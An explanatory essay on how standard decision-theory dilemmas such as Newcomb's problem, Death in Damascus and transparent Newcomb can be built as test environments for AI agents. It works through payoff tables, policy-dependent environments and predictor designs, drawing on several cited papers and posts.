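# Representing standard decision-theoretic dilemmas in environments for testing AI agents

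## The dilemmas, and what it means to put one in a test environment

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and what it wants. Much of the field's argument relies on a few short stories. In one, an agent chooses between boxes that a predictor has already filled based on a forecast of that choice. In another, the agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Philosophers mostly work through these dilemmas on paper, but they can also be built as programs. For the first, this means writing a small program with boxes, money and a predictor, running an artificial agent in it, and counting what the agent earns.

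In *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, the forum user lemonhope (2019) proposed a test world in which the standard dilemmas should at least be expressible. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) lists the post among those that attendees of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute summer programme wrote in a single day, and the post reads like a quick sketch with gaps. Its agents are *embedded*, meaning that their program and memory are part of the world they act in, where other things can read, copy or alter them. The term comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which contrasts such agents with the usual picture of an agent that is separate from its environment and acts on it from outside. In lemonhope's design, each agent is a program in a simulated computer memory, but most of what lemonhope asks for does not depend on that design.

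One remark in it is worth more than its length suggests. Setting up a dilemma is one problem, getting the agent to know what situation it is in is another, and getting it to act well is a third. lemonhope's example is about the plainest choice there is, $5 or $10. An agent that is to take the ten must first know that there are two actions and what each of them pays. The designer cannot simply write this knowledge into the agent, because the same agent code has to work in many dilemmas, and because an agent that passes a single dilemma is trivial to make. (One line of code that always takes the second option will do it.)

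Keeping the three tasks apart matters most when someone interprets a result. An agent can get the same low score because the programmer built the dilemma wrongly, because the agent never learned what it was facing, or because it knew what it was facing and still chose badly.

### Agents, environments and bandits

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by trial and error, an *environment* is the program that gives an agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. Suppose the environment is a machine with two levers. The left lever pays $1 on 30 percent of pulls, and the right on 60 percent. These odds never change. Each turn, the agent pulls one lever (its action) and gets a dollar or nothing (its reward). An environment like this, with one state in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward, is called a *bandit*, after the slot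 machine's nickname, "one-armed bandit".

The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. The lever machine has only one situation, so a policy is a single number, the probability of pulling the right lever. An agent that pulls the right lever with probability 0.9 earns 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.57 dollars a pull on average, and one that always pulls it earns 0.60. An agent that starts without knowing the payoffs can learn by trying both levers, keeping a running average for each, and shifting towards the one with the higher average.

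Most environments have more than one state. The standard model for them is the Markov decision process, which *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) describes as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state for each state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes early reward count for more than late reward. A state might be the position of the agent in a maze, or the positions and velocities of the balls on a billiards table. The state does not include the agent itself or its policy. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls this kind of model dualistic, because the agent and environment are separate and the environment receives only the agent's actions. This assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but most of the dilemmas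 depend on a connection between agent and environment that it rules out.

### Newcomb's problem, and three ways to choose

The best-known dilemma is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time in similar cases has put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has already made her prediction and left. On LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, the predictor is usually called Omega.

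| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor has predicted. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000.

For testing purposes, a decision theory is an algorithm. *Decision Theories*, an introductory post on LessWrong, describes it as a procedure that takes an agent's knowledge and goals and outputs an action, so a chess program is a simple example. Three such procedures recur in the literature, and they differ in how they treat a single probability. Everitt and colleagues treat the contents of box B as a hidden state *s*, fixed before the agent takes its action *a*. The agent needs a probability for *s*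 to calculate the value of an action, and the procedures disagree about whether that probability should change when the agent considers a different action.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the agent chooses the action whose causal effects are best, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. The choice cannot change what is already in the box, so the agent uses the unconditional probability P(*s*) for every action. If it gives probability *p* to the box being full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for any value of *p*.

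An agent following *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the action with the best expected outcome, treating the action itself as evidence about the world. The agent now uses P(*s* | *a*), the probability of the state given the action. If it one-boxes, the box is 99 percent likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. If it two-boxes, the box is 1 percent likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore one-boxes. It would do so even with a much less accurate predictor. With these payoffs, and the same accuracy for either choice, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with an everyday example, in which employers predict somewhat better than chance whether employees will prove trustworthy.

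*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, tells the agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if we suppose that one gives a different answer to a sum, we must suppose that the other does too. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent's procedure, so when the agent imagines the procedure outputting "two-box", it also imagines the model doing so and the box being empty. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

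EDT and FDT agree on Newcomb's problem, so distinguishing them requires another dilemma, such as the smoking lesion problem. In its imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not contain a model of the agent's decision, so the output of its decision procedure does not affect whether the lesion is present.

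| | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both boxes | defects | smokes |
| EDT | takes one box | cooperates | refrains |
| FDT | takes one box | cooperates | smokes |

These are the textbook verdicts, but an agent following some refinements of EDT would smoke and take both boxes. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4 percent of the responding philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3 percent favoured one-boxing.

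*Decision Theories* distinguishes CDT by its assumption that other agents' choices are independent of one's own, but a commenter beneath the post objects that the theories disagree even where there are no other agents. The smoking lesion seems to support the objection, since the lesion is not an agent. A programmer has to reproduce a particular link between the agent's choice and something the choice does not cause. Including another agent in the environment is one way to create such a link.

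The other dilemmas that come up for encoding are these:

- In transparent Newcomb both boxes are see-through, so the agent knows whether the million is there before it chooses, and the predictor has filled the box according to what the agent would do on seeing it.
- Death in Damascus has an agent choosing between two cities, with Death waiting in whichever one he predicted the agent would pick.
- The twin prisoner's dilemma sets an agent against a copy of itself: $1,000,000 each if both cooperate, $1,000 each if both defect, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing.
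- The 5-and-10 problem offers $5 or $10 to an agent that can prove theorems about its own code, and such an agent may talk itself into taking the five.
- The stag hunt, also on lemonhope's list, pays two hunters best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone comes home with nothing.

The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same four payoffs as the Newcomb table. The match reflects David Lewis's 1979 argument, cited by Yudkowsky and Soares, that the two problems have the same structure, with the twin in the predictor's place.

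### Why an ordinary environment is not enough

A first attempt at coding Newcomb's problem might be a bandit with two levers. One lever, labelled "one box", pays $1,000,000 on 99 percent of pulls and nothing otherwise. The other, labelled "both boxes", pays $1,000 on 99 percent of pulls and $1,001,000 on the rest. These payoffs match Newcomb's problem, but the dilemma is lost because the pull *causes* the payment. A CDT agent that knows how the machine works pulls "one box", as do agents that follow other decision theories. To keep the dilemma, the program has to settle the contents of the box before the agent acts, based on something that is correlated with the action but not caused by it.

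An ordinary environment has no such information. It reacts only to actions the agent has already taken, and before the first action there are none. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) express this limitation as a small theorem in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat an agent as a function that takes a history (the observations, rewards and actions so far) and returns the next action. A history is *possible* for an agent if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point. Two agents are *traditionally equivalent* if they act alike on every possible history, even if they act differently on impossible ones.

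If two such agents are placed in the same ordinary environment, and neither the agents nor the environment use randomness, both agents receive the same first observation. That history is possible for both, so they take the same action. The environment then gives both the same second observation, and this continues for as long as it runs. Their rewards are therefore identical, however elaborate the environment is.

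An *extended environment* avoids this problem because it may simulate the agent on any history and base its outputs on the result. Alexander and colleagues give a minimal example with two agents. The first always takes action *a*. The second also takes *a*, unless it has just taken *b*, in which case it takes *b* again. The second agent never takes *b* in the first place, so this exception never shows. Before the first move, the environment simulates the agent on a history in which it has just taken *b*, and gives a reward of 1 if the simulated agent takes *a* and 0 otherwise. All later rewards are 0. The first agent ends with 1 and the second with 0, although their observable behaviour is the same.

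Some of the dilemmas depend on such hidden differences, so this is more than a trick with impossible histories. In transparent Newcomb, whether the box is full depends on what the agent would do if it saw a full box, but an agent that finds the box empty never gets to show what it would have done. The paper's example is an obstacle course in which spikes appear if the agent *would* step on a certain button if there were one. There is no button, so the agent's record of steps does not explain the spikes.

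A simulation has to leave the real agent unchanged, so a programmer can't replace it by running the agent down one path, noting what it does, then resetting the environment and sending it down the other. Alexander and colleagues point out that resetting the environment doesn't reset the agent, which remembers the first path and may act differently on the second as a result.

A weaker relaxation of the ordinary model lets rewards depend on the agent's policy, as the formal encoding of Newcomb's problem does. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes several everyday settings of this type, such as roads where human drivers anticipate how an autonomous vehicle will drive.

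### What an encoding has to settle

An *encoding* is a runnable environment, with stated rules and payoffs, meant to have the structure of a given dilemma. Philosophers present the dilemmas as short stories and can leave vague some details that a program must specify, so two people who each encode Newcomb's problem may well produce environments in which different behaviour earns the highest payoff.

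Start with what the predictor predicts. It could be the action the agent is about to take, the probabilities in its policy, or what the agent would do in some situation that may never come up. For an agent that never randomises and faces the opaque box once, these come to the same thing. Let the agent randomise and they separate. Take an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.6, and a predictor that makes no mistakes about whatever it predicts:

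| Rule for filling box B | Agent's expected earnings |
|---|---|
| Full if one-boxing is the likelier action | $1,000,400 |
| Full if a separate random draw from the policy comes out "one box" | $600,400 |
| Full if the agent's actual draw will come out "one box" | $600,400 |
| Empty for any agent that randomises | $400 |

Under the rule that looks for the likelier action, this agent earns more on average than one that always one-boxes, which gets $1,000,000. It would earn even more if it one-boxed only 51 percent of the time. The two middle rules give the same average payoff but create different environments. With a separate draw, the agent gets $1,001,000 in 24 percent of runs and nothing in another 24 percent, outcomes that never occur when the predictor foresees the actual draw. A designer can also forbid randomising, which is simple, but many learning agents routinely randomise in order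 to explore.

A test environment also has to specify what information the prediction is based on, because the predictor's accuracy alone does not determine the dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and Everitt and colleagues note that a predictor facing an AI may be able to read its source code. But a predictor might also be right 99 percent of the time by looking only at the name of the agent's file, having found that agents whose files have certain names nearly always one-box. The file name, like the lesion, does not model the agent's decision, so an FDT agent that knew this would take both boxes, while an EDT agent might still take one. A predictor could also use past behaviour, which any ordinary environment can record. In a repeated game, however, each choice would then causally affect later predictions,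 and a CDT agent that considers later rounds may one-box for that reason alone. *Decision Theories* makes a parallel point about the prisoner's dilemma, where repetition can change what a CDT agent does.

What the designer tells the agent matters as much as how the environment works. In the philosophers' version, the agent knows the rules, the payoffs and the predictor's record, and Aryal and colleagues likewise let their agent know every aspect of the scenario. At the other extreme, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) treats a Newcomb-like choice as a variation on a two-armed bandit and assumes no prior knowledge of the problem's structure. Under CDT, EDT and FDT alike, an agent that doesn't suspect any link between its choice and the box's contents should take both boxes, so its choice doesn't show which theory it follows. lemonhope wanted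 something between the two, a world in which the agent could discover the facts. Some of those facts may concern the agent itself. Alexander and colleagues compare an extended environment to a game whose rules depend on what is in a box, which the player may look inside without penalty. The box stands for the agent itself, so a sensible agent would examine itself, just as a sensible player would look in the box.

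The last decision is how to score the agents. lemonhope's answer was to count dollars. A command takes an environment file and one or more agent files and returns what each agent collected, so anyone can run two agents through transparent Newcomb and see which made more. A designer could instead grade the choice of one box or two, but the grades would then depend on the designer's own decision theory. The simplest problem with scoring by money is luck. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a two-boxer will out-earn a one-boxer in about one pair of runs in fifty, because the predictor wrongly either filled the two-boxer's box or left the one-boxer's empty. Designers usually want to measure the *policy value*, which is the expected reward of following a policy, counting the environment's response to that policy. In Newcomb's problem with this predictor, the policy value is $990,000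 for always one-boxing and $11,000 for always two-boxing, though no single run pays either amount.

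## Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus: environments that respond to the agent's policy

In Newcomb's problem, the outcome depends on how the agent is disposed to choose, but an ordinary Markov decision process does not take that disposition as an input. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) adds it directly by giving the environment the agent's whole policy.

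*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* calls an environment that responds to the agent's policy a *Newcomblike decision process* (NDP). It differs from a Markov decision process only in that the transition function T and the reward function R also take the policy π as an argument. After action *a* in state *s*, the next state *s′* is T(*s*, *a*, π) and the reward is R(*s*, *a*, *s′*, π), and either may involve chance. Both functions must also cover actions that the policy never takes, so they specify, for example, what two-boxing would pay an agent that always one-boxes. An NDP whose T and R ignore π is an ordinary Markov decision process. An NDP with a single state is a *bandit NDP*, which is enough to represent Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus.

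Bell and colleagues motivate the definition with self-driving cars. Suppose a manufacturer tests a car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days bring fewer accidents and somewhat longer trips, and on balance the trial favours careful driving. The manufacturer then sells a fleet that always drives carefully. Other drivers find out that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off, so trips take much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The results differ because the trial compared two actions under one policy, while the fleet follows a different policy.

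A game in which the manufacturer moves first and the other drivers respond could also represent some of this. But players in a game choose whatever serves them best, while an NDP can respond to the policy in any way. This suits the dilemmas because Omega and Death have no payoffs in the stories, so the programmer only has to write a rule for what they do.

### The Newcomb bandit

In Bell and colleagues' encoding of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box always holds 5. The environment can make its own random draw from the agent's policy, which one-boxes with probability *p*, and fill the opaque box if the draw is "one box".

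| | Environment draws "one box" (probability *p*) | Environment draws "two boxes" (probability 1 − *p*) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 | 10*p* |
| Agent takes both boxes | 15 | 5 | 10*p* + 5 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more in either column, so it pays 5 more on average at every value of *p*. But the policy's average payoff rises with *p*. The agent always takes the opaque box, which brings in 10*p* on average, and it takes the transparent box with probability 1 − *p*, which adds 5(1 − *p*). The sum is 5 + 5*p*, so an agent that always two-boxes gets 5 and an agent that always one-boxes gets 10.

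This violates the Bellman optimality equation, on which much of reinforcement learning depends. In an ordinary decision process, the value of a state under the best policy equals the value of the best action in that state. In the Newcomb bandit, the best policy is worth 10, but under that policy the best action is to deviate and take both boxes, which is worth 15. An algorithm that ranks actions by their average reward, as value learners do, will therefore tend towards taking both boxes.

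### Predicting the action instead of the policy

Bell and colleagues say in a footnote that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's *action* with some fixed accuracy, and the environment can foresee any randomisation available to the agent. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent those versions.

If the predictor perfectly foresees the action the agent actually samples, one-boxing always yields 10 and two-boxing always yields 5. These payoffs depend only on the action, not on the policy π, so the learner again faces a two-armed bandit. The table compares the two kinds of prediction for an agent that one-boxes 80 percent of the time.

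| | Separate draw from the policy | Foresight of the actual draw |
|---|---|---|
| Average when the agent takes one box | 8 | 10 |
| Average when the agent takes both boxes | 13 | 5 |
| Policy value | 9 | 9 |

When the predictor foresees the actual draw, the policy's value is 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*), which is again 5 + 5*p*. The two environments therefore give every policy the same value but opposite feedback on the actions. An agent that keeps a running average for each lever finds a higher average for two-boxing in the first environment and for one-boxing in the second, where the averages and the policy value both favor one-boxing.

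The conflict persists for a CDT agent, which reasons about causes. If the agent knows that the predictor filled the box before it chose, it takes both boxes in the second environment too. The rewards alone don't reveal that order, so the programmer has to let the agent know about it. One way to build this order into the environment is to fix the *seed*, the number from which a pseudorandom generator computes its whole sequence. The environment runs a copy of the agent with that seed, fills the box according to what the copy does, and then runs the agent with the same seed.

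Bell and colleagues think the policy predictor is more realistic for AI. A program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code may be able to work out its probabilities without knowing the outcome of any particular draw.

A policy predictor also changes what EDT recommends. Suppose an agent knows that it one-boxes with probability 0.8. The environment samples its prediction independently of the agent's action, so the box is full with probability 0.8 whichever action the agent takes. P(*s* | *a*) then equals P(*s*), and an EDT agent prefers both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The EDT agent prefers one-boxing only if it compares whole policies, or if it doesn't know its own policy and treats its action as evidence about that policy. A designer who wants Newcomb's problem to separate EDT from CDT should therefore use an action predictor or an agent that is unsure of its own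 probabilities.

### Predictors that make mistakes

The predictor in the Newcomb bandit always reads the agent's policy correctly. Aryal and colleagues use a predictor that can misread it. In their version, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing.

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

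Their predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability

*p*(2α − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2α).

This equals α*p* + (1 − α)(1 − *p*), so an environment can implement the predictor by drawing an action from the agent's policy and switching it to the other action with probability 1 − α. With α = 1, the predictor predicts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes. With α = 0.5, it predicts one-boxing half the time for every agent, so the prediction does not depend on the policy.

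Aryal and colleagues state that one-boxing is the best policy when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing when it is below. The threshold follows from the same two-part sum as before. The opaque box is worth 10 times the probability that the predictor predicts one-boxing, and the transparent box adds 1 − *p*:

10[*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − *p*) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)*p*.

The value rises with *p* if 20α − 11 is positive, or α > 0.55. At α = 0.55 the term in *p* vanishes and every policy earns $5.50. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns $9 and always two-boxing earns $2.

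For a transparent box worth *K* and an opaque box worth *M*, the threshold for the predictor's accuracy is ½ + *K*/(2*M*). The traditional $1,000 and $1,000,000 give 0.5005, and Bell and colleagues' 5 and 10 give 0.75. If shrinking the prizes also shrinks the ratio of *M* to *K*, the predictor has to be more accurate to preserve the dilemma.

In all these cases the environment draws from the policy only once, so the policy value is a straight line in *p* and the best policy is always one extreme or the other, except at the threshold. If the environment instead draws three times and goes with the majority, the best policy for the Newcomb bandit, with its payoffs of 5 and 10, is to one-box about 91 percent of the time. The majority is "one box" in nearly 98 percent of runs, and the agent also collects the transparent box in the other 9 percent of its choices. It earns about 10.22, a little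 more than the 10 it would get from always one-boxing.

If the predictor knows *p* exactly and fills the box only if *p* is greater than one half, no policy is best. Earnings rise towards 12.5 as *p* falls towards one half, but at one half the box is empty and the agent earns 2.5. Bell and colleagues mostly avoid such cases by assuming that the NDP is *continuous*, meaning that small changes in the policy never make transitions or rewards jump. A continuous NDP always has a best policy. They consider the assumption realistic in many cases, because even an environment with access to the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact probabilities. It can always estimate them by sampling, and then the chance of a full box varies smoothly with the policy.

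### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew he was due to find him in Aleppo.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned the story into a decision problem in the 1970s. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicted the agent would be. CDT is unstable here. An agent that expects to stay concludes that Death is in Damascus and it should flee, but once it expects to flee, Aleppo looks like the dangerous city.

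In Bell and colleagues' encoding, the agent receives 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it meets him. Death's location can be a separate draw from the agent's policy, as in the Newcomb bandit. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability *p*, it avoids Death there with probability 1 − *p*, and it avoids him in Damascus with probability *p*. The policy value is

*p* × 10(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × 10*p* = 20*p*(1 − *p*).

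In Death in Damascus, always staying and always fleeing are both worth 0. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5. An ordinary Markov decision process has at least one best policy that never randomises, but this environment has none. Forbidding randomisation therefore gives every agent the minimum score here, though it makes little difference in Newcomb's problem.

This version is flawed as a test because a program that ignores its surroundings and picks actions at random gets the highest possible expected score. A learning agent that has not yet learned anything may also choose its actions about equally often, which would look like success.

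Bell and colleagues therefore also use an asymmetric version, in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still receives 5. Going to Aleppo is worth 5*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 5*p* on average, and staying in Damascus is worth 10*p*. The policy value is now

*p*(10 − 5*p*) + (1 − *p*) × 10*p* = 20*p* − 15*p*².

The expected payoff peaks at *p* = 2/3, where the agent averages about 6.67. Always fleeing scores 5 and always staying scores 0. Flipping a fair coin averages 6.25, which is close to the best score. Because a single run yields 0, 5 or 10, it would take several hundred runs of each agent to tell the two policies apart reliably. It is easier to check the policy directly to see whether the agent goes to Aleppo two times in three.

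### When Death knows how the coin will land

Death is more powerful in Yudkowsky and Soares's version. The world is deterministic, and Death predicts human behaviour perfectly from detailed past observations of the world's state. He works from an appointment book that lists people, days and places. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000.

This Death foresees the agent's actual choice, however the agent arrives at it, so the agent dies under every policy. All it can still control is the $1,000. The policy value is −1,000*p* dollars, taking death in Damascus as zero, and the best policy is to stay at home. With the same payoffs, a Death who only makes a separate draw from the policy leaves the agent much better off:

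| Policy | Death draws from the policy | Death foresees the actual draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | $0 | $0 |
| Always flee | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Toss a fair coin | $499,500 | −$500 |
| Best policy | Flee 49.975 percent of the time, about $499,500 | Always stay, $0 |

In Newcomb's problem, each policy has the same value whether the predictor perfectly predicts the policy or the action. In Death in Damascus, the two values can differ because the payoff depends on whether the agent's draw matches the predictor's. If the agent tosses a fair coin, an independent toss by the policy predictor differs from it half the time, while the action predictor's forecast always matches it.

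Yudkowsky and Soares use their version to argue against CDT. They see four ways for a CDT agent to escape its indecision: it can keep a false belief about where it is going, revise its plan until Death arrives, give up after some number of revisions, or choose using a pseudorandom source whose output it can't predict. The philosopher James Joyce has proposed a procedure similar to the last option. It leaves the agent assigning 50.05 percent to Damascus and 49.95 percent to Aleppo, where the slightly greater danger in Damascus cancels out the $1,000 saved. Death can predict the pseudorandom source's output, so the agent still dies, and nearly half the time it has also wasted $1,000 on the journey.

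They then offer this agent a *truly* random coin for $1. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so using it would give the agent a real 50 percent chance of surviving. The CDT agent declines because it treats Death's location as independent of its choice. It thinks it already has about an even chance without the coin, so the coin isn't worth a dollar.

In code, the difference between the two coins is whether the environment can read the agent's random seed. An environment that can copy the agent's random number generator and seed can implement the Death who foresees everything. If the seed is hidden and the environment has to make its own draw, it implements Bell and colleagues' Death. The two environments may share nearly all of their code, yet the agent should stay in Damascus in the first and toss a coin in the second. If the agent can also use an outside source of noise, even a Death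 who copies the seed can mispredict the agent's choice.

### What a believable Newcomb's problem needs

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) works out in detail how someone with present-day technology, ample money and a willingness to relax ethical standards could stage Newcomb's problem with human participants. Philosophers have often doubted that anyone could really face the problem. Arif Ahmed, for example, has called it a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever be in.

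Under Neal's conditions, the predictor examines a participant, makes a prediction and fills the boxes before the participant gets ample time to think. Thinking done before the prediction could cause it, which would give CDT a reason to favour one-boxing. Each participant plays once and cares only about the money. The population has to include some people who would take one box and some who would take both, since otherwise the predictor's task is trivial.

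The predictor also has to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, but it only has to beat the 50.05 percent threshold, and ordinary statistics can do that. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to a category in which 5 percent would one-box, and the other 20 percent belong to a category in which 55 percent would. If the predictor predicts the majority choice in each category, it is right about 73 percent of the one-boxers and 89 percent of the two-boxers. To make these rates equal, it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger. It is then right about 77 percent of both groups.

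Finding those percentages requires deceiving some people. People's answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do for real money, so the predictor has to give a sample of people what they believe is a real Newcomb's problem, with faked evidence of a good record. If their choices don't allow the accuracy it advertised, it advertises a lower figure to a fresh sample, and repeats this until the advertised accuracy matches what their choices allow. It can then give later participants a figure that is both true and well supported.

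Neal's hardest condition is that, given the action a participant takes, nothing else they know should change their probability that the prediction was correct. To illustrate how this can fail, he uses a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle named Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is one, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, and she learns nothing new about its contents from her own choice.

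The predictor can avoid this by hiding its categories, or by using ones that people can't place themselves in, such as gene variants or brain volume. Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat. A participant who thinks of an unusually clever argument for two-boxing may doubt that a predictor who knows only their category anticipated it. Neal uses several probability models to show that private knowledge doesn't have to spoil the problem, but admits that it is hard to guarantee that it won't. He doubts that anyone will ever run the scenario, but his argument only requires that people can easily imagine it being real.

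The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky came fairly close to a real instance of Newcomb's problem in an experiment they reported in 1992. They told 40 participants that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted the next one. According to the instructions, 92 percent of those who took only the opaque box had found the prize in it, against 17 percent of those who took both. In the experiment, 65 percent of participants took only the opaque box. Neal doesn't count it as a real instance because the program didn't exist, the stakes were around a dollar, and people had little time to think.

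Randomising can also violate the condition on knowledge. In another of Neal's examples, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly. It predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, so it is right 80 percent of the time for either action. But a participant who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can deduce that the box is full, whichever action the draw selects. An artificial agent that knows its own policy can make a similar deduction in the Newcomb bandit, but only about the probability that the box is full.

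Neal writes mainly about human participants, and some of the difficulties he describes are smaller when the participant is a program. A designer can run the program thousands of times to measure how it chooses, without having to recruit and deceive people. But the predictor's stated accuracy must still match its actual accuracy, and changing the accuracy stated to the agent can change the agent's choices and therefore the actual accuracy. The condition on knowledge may be harder to meet if the agent can read its own code.

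Neal concludes that two-boxing is rational when the predictor relies on categories. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as a functionalist about the mind would accept, participants can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. He argues that CDT then also recommends one-boxing.

### Getting at the policy, and a rule for randomness

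The environment can obtain the agent's policy by reading it or by sampling from it. Aryal and colleagues have the environment read it. Their agent compares a finite set of candidate policies, picks the best and draws an action from it. The program then passes both the policy and the action to the environment. Reading the policy works for any agent that stores its probabilities explicitly.

Some agents reveal their probabilities only by acting, so the environment has to run them. The encodings of Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus need only one extra run per round. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the extra run produces "one box" with probability *p*, so the environment doesn't need the value of *p*. The extra run must use fresh random numbers and the agent's current policy, which changes from round to round in a learning agent. It must also present the same situation as the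 real run, because if the agent notices a difference and behaves differently, the environment is sampling the wrong policy.

Neal's point about simulation applies to these extra runs. Suppose a CDT agent knows how the Newcomb bandit works, can't tell the extra run from the real one, considers them equally likely, and cares about what the real run earns. One-boxing causes the environment to put 10 in the box if the agent is in the extra run, while two-boxing gains it 5 if it is in the real run. One-boxing is therefore worth more on average, so the CDT agent one-boxes, and the environment no longer distinguishes CDT from FDT. Reading the probabilities directly avoids this problem, at least if no further copy of the agent has to choose.

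The designer also has to state what happens when an agent randomises. In Nozick's 1969 version, the predictor leaves the box empty. Neal finds this unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. The rule also creates a practical problem, because learning agents that explore by randomising would find the box empty every time and could never learn from experience to favour one-boxing.

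The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested filling the box with probability *p*, which is the rule in Bell and colleagues' bandit. Exploration reduces an agent's reward less under this rule, and an agent that one-boxes 95 percent of the time earns 9.75 out of a possible 10. But as Neal observes, the predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half. The prediction matches the action with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 100 percent for an agent that never randomises, 82 percent for one that one-boxes nine times in ten, and 50 percent for one that tosses a fair coin. A designer who tells every agent that the predictor is 99 percent accurate therefore misdescribes the environment to some of them.

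## Transparent Newcomb: environments that respond to what the agent would do in another situation

In transparent Newcomb, both boxes are see-through, so the agent sees the $1,000 in box A and whether box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing before it chooses to take only box B or both boxes. Taking both gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if box B is empty.

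In the opaque version, the predictor puts the million in box B if the agent will one-box. That rule doesn't work in the transparent version, because the agent sees what is in the box before choosing and its choice can depend on it. An agent that never randomises has four possible policies, and for two of them the rule doesn't determine what goes in the box.

| Policy | Contents of box B that make the prediction correct |
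|---|---|
| Always one-box | Full |
| Always two-box | Empty |
| One-box only if box B is full | Full or empty |
| One-box only if box B is empty | Neither |

Suppose a program implements the rule by guessing the contents of box B, running the agent on that guess, correcting the contents to match the agent's choice, and repeating until nothing changes. If the agent one-boxes only when the box is full, the program settles on whatever it guessed first. If the agent one-boxes only when the box is empty, the program never stops. Filling the box at random doesn't solve this. If the box is full half the time, the second agent one-boxes half the time, so the frequencies agree, but every prediction is wrong.

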